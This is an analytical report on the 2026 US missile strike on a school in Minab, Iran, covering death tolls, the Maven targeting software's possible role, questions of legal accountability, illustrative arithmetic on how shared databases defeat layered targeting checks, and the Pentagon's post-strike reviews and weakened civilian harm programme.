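Bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9.40 a.m. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing, and staff at the Minab school phoned parents and asked them to come early. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10.45, and the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran puts it between 10.30 and 11.30, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Witnesses put it towards the end of that range. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers remembered the time as 11.16, and a father told the Post he had arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door when the building was hit.

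Experts told TIME (2026) that a missile filmed diving into the site beside the school was a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or damaged in an attack on the base, according to the AP report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

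The duty to cancel an attack once the target proves not to be military had little practical effect here, because the crew that launches a Tomahawk is too far away to see the building. A drone overhead could have shown several hundred children arriving that morning, but no report mentions one.

The mission counted two hits on the school, while Iran's education ministry said there were three. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles. The teacher in the yard thought less than a minute passed, and the father remembered five or ten seconds, so the later missiles were almost certainly in the air before the first one landed. Some accounts imply a longer gap because they describe the principal moving pupils to the prayer room and calling parents after the first explosion, but the calls may have begun earlier, when the schools closed.

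Counts of the dead have moved closer together over time.

| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in the Oman Observer | March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Just Security | March 2026 | At least 165 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars | April 2026 | 156, among them 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | July 2026 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| UN mission, in YAC News | September 2026 | At least 156 |
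| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | September 2026 | 168, most of them children |
| Bloomberg, in Erfan | September 2026 | More than 150, at least 123 of them children |
| Airwars | October 2026 | At least 157, among them 123 children |

The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 after an investigation in which many of the dead could be identified only by DNA. Airwars compiled its own list of names from many sources, and its total was within one of the revised toll. The count of 168 children and 14 teachers is probably a garbled version of the earlier total, which included the adults.

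### What part did AI play?

Investigators looked at whether AI models or other software were to blame, and in March officials told the Times that a common kind of human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who build target lists years in advance. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the strikes on the hospital in Kunduz and the car in Kabul, which the United States called a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Forces made such errors well before Maven could have caused them.

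By September the emphasis had changed, and officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was a contributing factor, together with flawed intelligence, old imagery and the staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is a much stronger claim. According to Bloomberg, Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

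Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since given Maven a function for finding such inconsistencies. Both sides could be telling the truth. If staff thought the software was checking the age of the data, and the company thought staff were doing so, neither checked it, even though nothing malfunctioned.

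Most of the disagreement about AI's role comes from not specifying what it is supposed to have done. AI almost certainly did not invent the target. The military label dates from when the building was part of the base, and a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list. No outsider has established how the old record ended up in the first day's strikes. Maven suggested and ranked targets for the operation, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, but the Post could not determine whether the school was among them. If the software picked this record out of thousands and ranked it near the top, AI nominated the school in the sense that matters for the strike, even though people had written the label.

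Just Security raises the related possibility that a tool like Maven "laundered" the old error by giving it false analytical confidence. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that AI could have made the existing failures worse without having created the faulty intelligence. This is plausible, but it is an argument about such systems in general, and there is almost no public evidence of what officers saw on their screens.

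CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. CNN describes a platform full of warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg describes staff waiting for a warning from Maven that never came. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the system where analysts develop targets but did not carry over to the one where officers approved them. Or perhaps there was one general alert about old records, which people dismissed, and none about Minab. The first explanation would put the blame on the connection between the two systems, and the second on the commanders who dismissed the alert.

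The pace may be the strongest link to AI, since Maven helped staff prepare the first day's thousand targets at short notice. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, argues that speed and scale leave very little time to verify targets, and that people who hand part of their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. But the Minab compound was a fixed site known for decades, the kind of target that can be checked years before a war. The mistake had already gone uncorrected for ten years under a slower process, and the fast campaign removed the last chance to find it.

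### An honest mistake?

Just Security concludes that an attack on the school violates the rule of distinction on its face, whatever the officers believed, because the school was a civilian object. Under the American reading of the law, however, an attack satisfies the rule if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have. The honest-mistake defence would be that officers used an official record from the responsible agency and that nobody in the chain knew about the school.

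Nobody has produced evidence of bad faith, so this defence depends on what counts as "reasonable". Hegseth alleged in March that Iran fires missiles from schools, but his office added nothing when the Post asked about it. The allegation would not help here anyway, because officers who did not know that the building was a school cannot have decided that it had lost a school's protection.

A failure to take precautions is easier to show because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the United States appears not to have taken all feasible precautions. Just Security argues the same in more detail: the site was fixed, the conversion was visible in unclassified images, and the information was years out of date. The usual excuse is lack of time. An enemy disperses its forces once the bombing starts, which is a good reason to hit missile launchers in the first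 hour, but a much weaker reason to hit a building that could not move, in a war whose starting date the attackers had chosen.

Whether the strike was also a war crime depends on what commanders knew. A prosecution was unlikely, according to a March analysis in Just Security. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Command responsibility requires that a commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information. According to the analysis, there was little prospect of showing this without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned.

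Four months later, CNN reported the warnings. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to proceed "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams. The warnings make the case look less like carelessness and more like recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, but they do not prove recklessness. Someone who knows a list is old knows that some of its targets are probably wrong, perhaps badly wrong, but not that this one is a school. A prosecutor would want to know how many records carried the warning, what it said, and whether anyone discussed civilians when deciding to go ahead.

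The answer also depends on which text a court applies. Additional Protocol I covers acts committed "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the Red Cross's commentary. The International Criminal Court's statute is narrower. The United States is not a party to either treaty.

On 17 September the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks when it struck Minab and the town of Lamerd on the same day. The mission also found that the missile in Minab hit exactly what it was aimed at. In law, however, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and a precise attack on a school meets that definition. The charge probably avoids the hardest question of proof, since a charge of deliberately attacking civilians would require showing that someone knew the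 target was a school.

The mission used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis, official Iranian statements and the 73 interviews it drew on for its whole report. These sources are good evidence of where the missiles were aimed but weak evidence of what the people aiming them believed. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also lower than a criminal court would need, and its report is not binding. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as the AP reports them, addressed the evidence about the school.

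Lawyers are still arguing over the less serious charge, that the strike violated humanitarian law. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) analyzes whether the available evidence shows such a violation. Its first part was published on 17 November.

Just Security considers American military law more promising than international law for prosecuting individuals. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, including by negligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The prosecutor would only have to prove that a service member had a duty to update or verify the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it. The prosecutor would first need to identify that person, and the Post's source could not say for certain which of two organisations was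 responsible for the record.

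## How errors combine across the checks

Staff reviewed the school building in Minab several times after 2019 and left its military label in place each time. A wrong nomination has to get past every check before a strike, but adding checks helps only if they tend to miss different targets. All the numbers in the examples are illustrative, because armed forces do not publish how often their checks catch a mistake.

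### Checks that miss different targets

Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Vetting catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the no-strike comparison catches half of those that remain, and the last review before the strike catches half of the rest.

wrong strikes = nominations × share wrong × share that each check misses

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

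Of the 50 wrong nominations, 10 get past vetting, 5 get past the comparison, and on average 2.5 end in a strike. Together the three checks stop 95 per cent of the errors, even though two of them catch only half of the errors that reach them. A fourth check that caught half of the remaining errors would reduce the average to 1.25.

This multiplication assumes that the checks are independent, meaning an error that vetting misses is no harder for the next check to catch than any other error. A mistyped coordinate may come close to meeting this assumption. Vetting staff could overlook it, but the analyst searching the surroundings for civilian buildings might still notice that the aimpoint is in a field.

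### A record that every check trusts

If 40 per cent of the errors, or 20 of the 50, come from outdated entries in a database that all three checks rely on, all 20 get through. Vetting staff find that the file matches the database, the software finds no school or hospital code, and the last reviewer sees two clean results. The checks miss 5 per cent of the other 30, or 1.5, so 21.5 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 2.5. Reviewers missed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in this way because every database had its old address.

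Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, discusses it for the systems that protect the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and gives a formula for two protective barriers:

probability that both fail = q<sub>cc</sub> + (1 − q<sub>cc</sub>) × q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub>

Here q<sub>cc</sub> is the probability that one shared cause defeats both barriers, while q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that each fails for its own reasons when there is no shared cause. Extending the formula to the three checks gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, and 43 per cent of 50 is 21.5. Sakharov offers the formula only as an illustration. When the barriers are otherwise good, even an unlikely shared cause can account for most joint failures, because improving the barriers shrinks only the second term.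 If ten valves each fail independently once in a hundred times, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ times. If 1 per cent of each valve's failures instead come from a cause that disables all of them, they fail together about once in 10,000 times.

That 1 per cent is what engineers call the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. In the targeting example, the beta factor for vetting would be 77 per cent, since 20 of the 26 errors that vetting misses come from the shared database.

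The next table varies the share of errors that come from the database and adds a fourth check, which catches half of the errors visible to it. The figures are again illustrative.

| Errors from the shared database | Wrong strikes with three checks | With a fourth check on the same database | With a fourth check on a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
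| 10% | 7.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 21.5 | 20.8 | 10.8 |

When 40 per cent of the errors come from the database, another check on the same data prevents less than one wrong strike, because it can only catch errors among the 1.5 that came from elsewhere. Even a perfect check of this kind would leave the 20 that came from the database. A check with its own source of information would prevent more wrong strikes than that perfect check if it caught as little as 7 per cent of the remaining errors. A phone call to an aid group that works in the town might catch that many.

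Comparing 2.5 with 21.5 is a little unfair, because the shared database also makes each check worse on average. Vetting now catches 24 of the 50 errors, or 48 per cent instead of 80, and each of the other two checks would catch 30 per cent if it saw all 50. Someone who measured those three rates separately and multiplied them would expect 12.7 wrong strikes. The real total of 21.5 is still much higher because the checks miss the same targets. To learn how well its checks work together, a command therefore has to run them all on the same set of known errors.

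### Separate reviewers with the same information

Sakharov distinguishes redundancy, having more than one element that can do a job, from independence, in which one element's failure does not make another's much more likely. Using different sensors or methods helps but does not guarantee independence. At the collider, several kinds of monitor can detect a fault in different ways and still rely on the same equipment to get rid of the beam.

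The same problem can occur under the Israeli military's rule that analysts must examine each target independently. A second analyst who reads the same phone records as the model would satisfy the rule, but would rarely discover that a phone had changed hands. AI errors are also hard for any reviewer to spot because they now tend to be plausible, as Kahn and colleagues note.

RUSI reasons that software able to read far more intelligence than a person can would reduce unintended casualties if more intelligence improves accuracy and the software neither raises frequent false alarms nor misses important information. The first condition is doubtful when a building's label is out of date, because recent reports about the building may not cover how it is used.

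An accurate check can also miss most errors if staff use it only when a weaker check raises a doubt. According to Albergotti, US reviewers usually sent a target for computer comparison of old and new satellite images only after they had noticed something odd. Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison finds 90 per cent of the changed buildings it examines, but reviewers notice something odd about only one in ten changed buildings. On average, it would then catch 1.8 of the 20 errors from the database, compared with 18 if staff ran it on every target.

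### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Models that score people can wrongly flag many civilians even at a low error rate, because nearly everyone they score is a civilian. Suppose a model scores one million adults, of whom 3 per cent, or 30,000, are militants, and it flags 90 per cent of the militants and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would make 27,000 correct flags and 9,700 wrong ones, so about 74 per cent of its flags would be correct. The total of 36,700 is close to the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, but the inputs are illustrative and not Lavender's, so the 74 per cent is not an estimate for Lavender.

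Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of militants it finds. Accuracy is the share of all one million people it sorts correctly, here 98.7 per cent. Accuracy is nearly useless when militants are rare, because a model that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate.

News reports about Lavender seldom specify which of these the 90 per cent figure was. Fortune (2024) wrote that the system was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants", which could describe precision or recall. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, wrote of a 10 per cent error rate that may have led to the misidentification of thousands of civilians. The table applies three readings of the figure to the same illustrative population.

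| Meaning of "90%" | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: 90% of 37,000 flagged people are militants | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Recall: the model flags 90% of militants, and 1% of others | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Accuracy: the model sorts 90% of all adults correctly, and flags 90% of militants | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |

The precision row has 33,300 correct flags, but this population has only 30,000 militants, so a 37,000-name list could not be 90 per cent precise unless there were at least 3,300 more. Nor could 90 per cent be the model's accuracy with a list of that length, because the lowest possible accuracy is 93 per cent. Even if everyone on the list were a civilian, the model would have made only 67,000 mistakes, including the 30,000 militants it failed to flag.

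The 90 per cent figure most likely refers to precision. According to a report archived in the AI Incident Database, Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, got the figure by sampling Lavender's predictions at random and cross-checking them. If the sample came from the flagged names, it measured precision and could not show how many militants the model had missed. If the people checking relied on the same intelligence that produced the scores, they would have confirmed its errors, and the true precision would be below 90 per cent.

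Precision also falls quickly when officers lower the cut-off score. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lower cut-off flags 95 per cent of the militants and 3 per cent of everyone else. This adds 20,900 names to the list, but only 1,500 of them belong to militants, so 93 per cent of the new names are wrong. About half of the whole list is still correct.

### More nominations for the same staff

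CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's strikes in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If a command's staff does not grow with its nominations, its staff have less time for each file, and the checks catch fewer errors while more errors reach them.

How steeply the catch rate falls is not known. One simple assumption is that every minute of review gives the same chance of finding an error that is still undetected. Halving the time then raises the share missed to its square root. Vetting would miss 45 per cent of errors instead of 20, and the other two checks would miss 71 per cent each instead of 50. The illustrative results, with 5 per cent of nominations wrong throughout, are:

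| Nominations | Wrong nominations | Share missed by independent checks | Wrong strikes, independent checks | Wrong strikes, 40% of errors from a shared database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 22% | 22 | 53 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 55% | 137 | 182 |

If the checks are independent, doubling nominations from 1,000 to 2,000 produces nine times as many wrong strikes. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the no-strike check catches a smaller share of errors as nominations rise, while software can run that check on any number of targets without slowing down. If the check keeps catching half of the errors it sees, about 16 wrong strikes go ahead at 2,000 nominations instead of 22. That is still more than six times the number at 1,000 nominations.

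At 1,000 nominations the shared database is the main danger, but at 5,000 the two columns differ little, because hurried checks miss most errors whatever their source. Correcting the database and then raising the pace fivefold would lead to many more wrong strikes than leaving both unchanged.

Hiring more reviewers would avoid this. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the recommendations of Gospel and Lavender might have been a useful start if the Israeli military had employed enough analysts to examine each one further. RUSI points out that cross-checking by several people would use up some of the time that AI had saved. Commanders who adopted the software for its speed will not like losing that time. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as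 possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### When AI lowers the number of wrong strikes

AI can also reduce wrong strikes under the same arithmetic. Suppose that software compares every target with fresh images, public maps and school websites, and catches 80 per cent of the errors that get past the other three checks, including those from the database. At 1,000 nominations, wrong strikes fall from 21.5 to 4.3. At 2,000 they fall from 53 to about 11, so the command could double its pace from 1,000 and still make about half its original number of mistakes. At 5,000 there are about 36 wrong strikes, more than the original 21.5.

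The software must not fail for the same reasons as the checks it joins. It needs information that did not come from the target database, and staff have to run it on every target, including those that nobody doubts. The model should classify a building before it is given the official label, because a model given "naval depot" first may interpret the image to fit. Even then the check is only partly independent, because a clinic in a poor district may have no website and appear on no public map.

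Staff must also have time to act on the warnings. If the software in the example wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 correct targets, staff receive about 17 real warnings and 48 false ones, which is manageable. At 30 per cent, the false warnings rise to 285. Sakharov notes that frequent unnecessary interventions can hide genuine faults, and CNN's account of commanders who bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence on Iran suggests this is a practical risk in targeting too.

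The US military has moved partway towards such a check. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Besides flagging inconsistencies, the software can now help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, and analysts get more open-source information. The added information is the more valuable change, because a program that reassesses only the existing intelligence has the same gaps as that intelligence.

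Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry stays in place after the software flags it unless a person changes it. If a clinic listed as a depot appears on five successive target lists, and the software has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching the error each time, the chance that it catches the error all five times is only 33 per cent.

There is little evidence from actual use, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an Airwars investigation, found no evidence that Maven's early image recognition reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the software was introduced. The rise may have had other causes, and the US still classifies how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria Maven's algorithms aided, so outsiders cannot easily separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the campaign.

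Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review. One would want a separate check to catch what people miss, but this detection was used to add a target, not to question one.

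## What reviews after a strike find, and where the findings go

A command can learn from a strike like the one in Barisha only if somebody finds out afterwards who was in the vehicle. US forces review their strikes in several ways, but routine reviews mostly measure whether a strike did what its planners intended. An analyst who compares the damage with the target file can therefore record the bombing of a mislabelled building as a success.

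### From damage assessment to investigation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the routine reviews in an instruction, CJCSI 3162.02A, and added interim guidance in September 2024. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) counts that guidance as progress towards improving targeting staff's knowledge of civilians. The Joint Targeting School teaches the same method in its five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026).

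Battle damage assessment has three phases. Suppose a bomb has hit the depot that had become a clinic. In phase 1, analysts study the first video and images to see whether the bomb landed where it should have and how much of the building is left. In phase 2, they use more sources to judge whether the target can still function. A collapsed roof would put either a depot or a clinic out of use, so neither phase is likely to reveal that the building was mislabeled.

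In phase 3, analysts assess how the loss affects the enemy's overall ammunition supply. They are more likely to notice the mistake in this phase, because losing a clinic does not cause a shortage of shells. The DIA, which normally does this work, reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report. The DIA also runs the target database, so it can correct a wrong label when it finds one.

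Collateral damage assessment covers what the strike damaged around the target. Analysts could use it to correct the tables behind the estimates, though by early 2021 nobody had systematically compared the assessments with the estimates. If a building was wrongly identified as a depot, the assessment, like the estimate, leaves out the building itself because its destruction was intended.

The Department of Defense's policy on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), requires commands to start a civilian harm assessment promptly when they learn that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians. The information can come from an aid group, a newspaper or a member of the public. The assessment should establish how many people the operation harmed and why.

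When a strike damages only property, the regional commander decides whether to assess it. The Department of Defense suggests, for example, assessing damage to places in Category I of the no-strike list and some in Category II. A clinic that the database lists as a depot is in neither category, so if a bomb destroyed it on a night when it was empty, the command might never review the strike.

A commander can also order a formal investigation, in addition to or instead of an assessment. The Pentagon uses investigations for questions that an assessment did not answer, for possible misconduct, and for cases that are especially complex or significant.

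| Review | Main question | What the result could correct | Would it show that the "depot" was a clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment, phases 1 and 2 | Did the weapon hit, and can the target still function? | The target's recorded condition | Probably not |
| Battle damage assessment, phase 3 | What has the enemy's wider system lost? | The target's label | Quite possibly |
| Collateral damage assessment | What did the strike damage nearby? | The tables behind the estimate | Only by chance |
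| Civilian harm assessment | Did US forces hurt civilians, and how? | The official toll and the command's procedures | Yes, if somebody reports the victims |
| Formal investigation | What went wrong, and was there misconduct? | Procedures, and any record that investigators trace | Yes, if a commander orders one |

Corrections depend on people passing them on. Commands must have a process for considering and adopting lessons from their assessments, but the department lets them decide which record, table or program a lesson should change. The department names intelligence staff, allies and aid organisations among those who should propose places for the no-strike list, but not the cells that assess civilian harm.

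The public record does not show whether confirmed mistakes reach the engineers who train the AI models. Models trained on old strike records could easily learn the wrong thing. If analysts close the clinic's file as "depot, destroyed" and somebody later trains a model on past strikes, the model learns that a building like the clinic is a depot.

### The "more likely than not" test

Reviewers ask whether a US operation more likely than not hurt civilians, given the information they have. In doubtful cases, the Department of Defense tells them to accept a report of harm if there is reason to believe that the operation hurt civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it did not. Reviewers don't need imagery or proof that civilians died, and a positive finding does not imply that anyone broke the law.

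Suppose a doctor reports eight dead in the former depot, and the command's video shows the roof falling in and nobody outside. The video does not show who was inside, so it gives no reason to doubt the doctor, and the report should pass.

This rule makes it harder to defend a remark by the commander of the Iran war, who in May 2026 dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate them, according to The Intercept. A command that cannot check a report is supposed to weigh the information it has. Lack of corroboration would justify rejecting a report only if there was already little reason to believe it.

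The quality of an assessment also depends on who does it. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that only a few commands had exercised their assessment cells and that the staff lacked training. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer, so two commands could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

### Official and outside counts

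The largest known gap between military and on-the-ground counts comes from the air war against Islamic State. For *The Uncounted* (The New York Times Magazine, 2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and witnesses. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The coalition had reported civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

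Khan and Gopal's rate comes from towns and villages that Islamic State had held, while the coalition's also covers strikes in open country, where civilians were less likely to be nearby. This may explain some of the 31-fold difference between the rates, but hardly all of it.

A mistaken strike can look like a success. In September 2015 a coalition strike hit two houses in Mosul that belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four members of the family. The coalition then published video of the strike and described it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The bombs had hit what the planners aimed at, so nothing in the video would have led a reviewer to question the strike.

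In 2021 The New York Times published Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 confidential assessments from the same war, obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The military had accepted 216 of the reports of civilian harm as credible. Its reviewers had visited the site of a strike in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They often rejected a report because the video showed no civilians, even though the camera could not see under a roof or had recorded only a few seconds after the explosion. The files rarely recorded any effort to find root causes or draw lessons.

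The Pentagon's latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, sent to Congress in August 2026, lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen that April. The total for 2024 was two killed and two injured, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
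| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

The text about Saada swaps the last pair of figures and gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The published totals match the table, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also gives 68 deaths. If the text were right, the year's total would be 132.

Outside counts for Yemen are higher, but by a much smaller margin than in Iraq. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights counted 213 civilians killed in 46 US strike incidents between December 2023 and May 2025, according to Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 208 of them died after President Trump returned to office. Airwars estimated that 224 civilians were killed in the campaign of March to May 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *March–May 2025 United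 States attacks in Yemen*. By Airwars' count, 52 days of bombing killed almost as many civilians as the previous 23 years of US strikes there, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*.

The Pentagon has acknowledged about three-quarters of the deaths that Mwatana attributes to 2025, but in only three incidents. If the two agree roughly on those three, the other 55 deaths came in smaller numbers across many strikes. A strike that kills a family in a wrongly identified house may not reach the news as quickly as one that kills 80 people at a port, and a command that reviews mostly well-known cases will learn little about the routine errors in its records. The gap may narrow, because in February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, all reported by non-governmental organisations.

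The official count also depends on whom the Department of War regards as a civilian. It leaves out people the department considers to have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. The count includes no civilian casualties in the region covered by Southern Command, which began strikes in 2025 on people it calls narco-terrorists.

Evidence from outside the military can change a finding years later. After civil society organisations sent in new information about a 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia, Africa Command re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed people again, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. In Yemen, the units involved made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested, relying instead on US intelligence, imagery and open sources. When people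 are killed inside a building, US intelligence and imagery may add little to the file that led to the strike.

### Wrong target, or harm near the right one

In the assessments the Times obtained, the military blamed misidentification for only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification played a major part in 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of deaths and injuries. On those figures, strikes on wrong targets killed or injured, on average, more than twice as many civilians as other strikes. One would expect this if the estimate of civilian harm leaves out everyone inside a building that staff believe to be military.

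The newspaper did not pick its sites at random, so 17 per cent is a rough figure. Khan and Gopal's survey suggests a higher one, because they found no sign of an Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians. A target could have left without a trace, in which case half would be too high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 and 2015 that misidentified targets caused most collateral damage incidents.

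It is hard to see how 4 per cent and "most" can both be right. The most likely explanation for the low figure is that reviewers worked from the military's own video and target files, which can show that fragments reached the house next door but rarely show that the target was a home. A review of this kind is therefore more likely to miss misidentification than any other cause.

The three Yemen strikes probably include both kinds of harm. Central Command announced at the time that it had meant to destroy the fuel port at Ras Isa, so the 80 people killed there were at the intended target. At Saada the strike hit a migrant detention centre. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to examine both attacks as possible war crimes. The Pentagon's report does not explain what went wrong in any of the three strikes, although one stated purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of harm. Without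 that explanation, a reader in Congress cannot tell whether to ask for a better database, better estimates or different limits on what may be attacked.

### The civilian harm programme

The Pentagon tried to repair this process in August 2022 with its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. Few of the ideas were new. The GAO found that the plan included 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, the oldest from 2013.

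Several of the actions addressed misidentification directly. The plan called for "red teams", people assigned to look for ways a strike team might be wrong, and the Army held its first new course for them in the autumn of 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to help the regional commands, and a shared data platform was to hold every assessment in a standard form so staff could compare cases across commands.

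The Department of Defense Inspector General judged that by February 2025 most of the objectives were mostly complete and the rest partly complete. By the end of September none was complete, and all were at risk. Commands had struggled from the start to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action to an office until December 2024. The data platform was due on 1 October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

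In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate the center or shrink it drastically. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the commands and services made cuts without one. The Army stopped paying for the data platform and the red-team instructors, and one command had given up most of its civilian harm staff by March 2025. The center's staff fell from 40 to seven civilians and two service members, according to The Intercept (2026).

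The Pentagon gave its reasons mainly in reply to the inspector general. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and thought the center and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that one of those priorities is what Hegseth calls lethality. The Joint Staff said that the red-team course ended for lack of money and that it was exploring other training with the University at Albany.

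Officials on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands warned the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual work, and that cutting the programme raises the risk to US forces and their missions.

Colby's reading of the law is weak. The statute requires the senior official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, not only to hold the title, and it gives the center specific tasks. Without the data platform, the center lacks the tool it was meant to use for three of its nine legal purposes. At a House hearing in May 2026, Representative Adam Smith told the Army, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* attributes the same conclusion to the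 inspector general, who wrote more cautiously in the summary of findings that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires.

Nobody can show how many lives the programme saved or would have saved. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. This is plausible, but when the GAO asked the Pentagon in 2024 to set measures of the programme's effect, the Pentagon refused. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's civilian protection center was cut back shortly after it became fully operational and had little time to show its value.

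The plan called for standard terms for degrees of certainty. The Joint Staff added such terms to its doctrine, which is only advisory, but never defined how certain an officer must be to establish positive identification. When the programme was in better shape, the Joint Staff disputed that the plan required such a definition. Two commands can therefore both report a positive identification when one is nearly sure and the other thinks it likely. This affects every check that follows a nomination, and a reviewer who later finds a mistake has no standard to measure it against.

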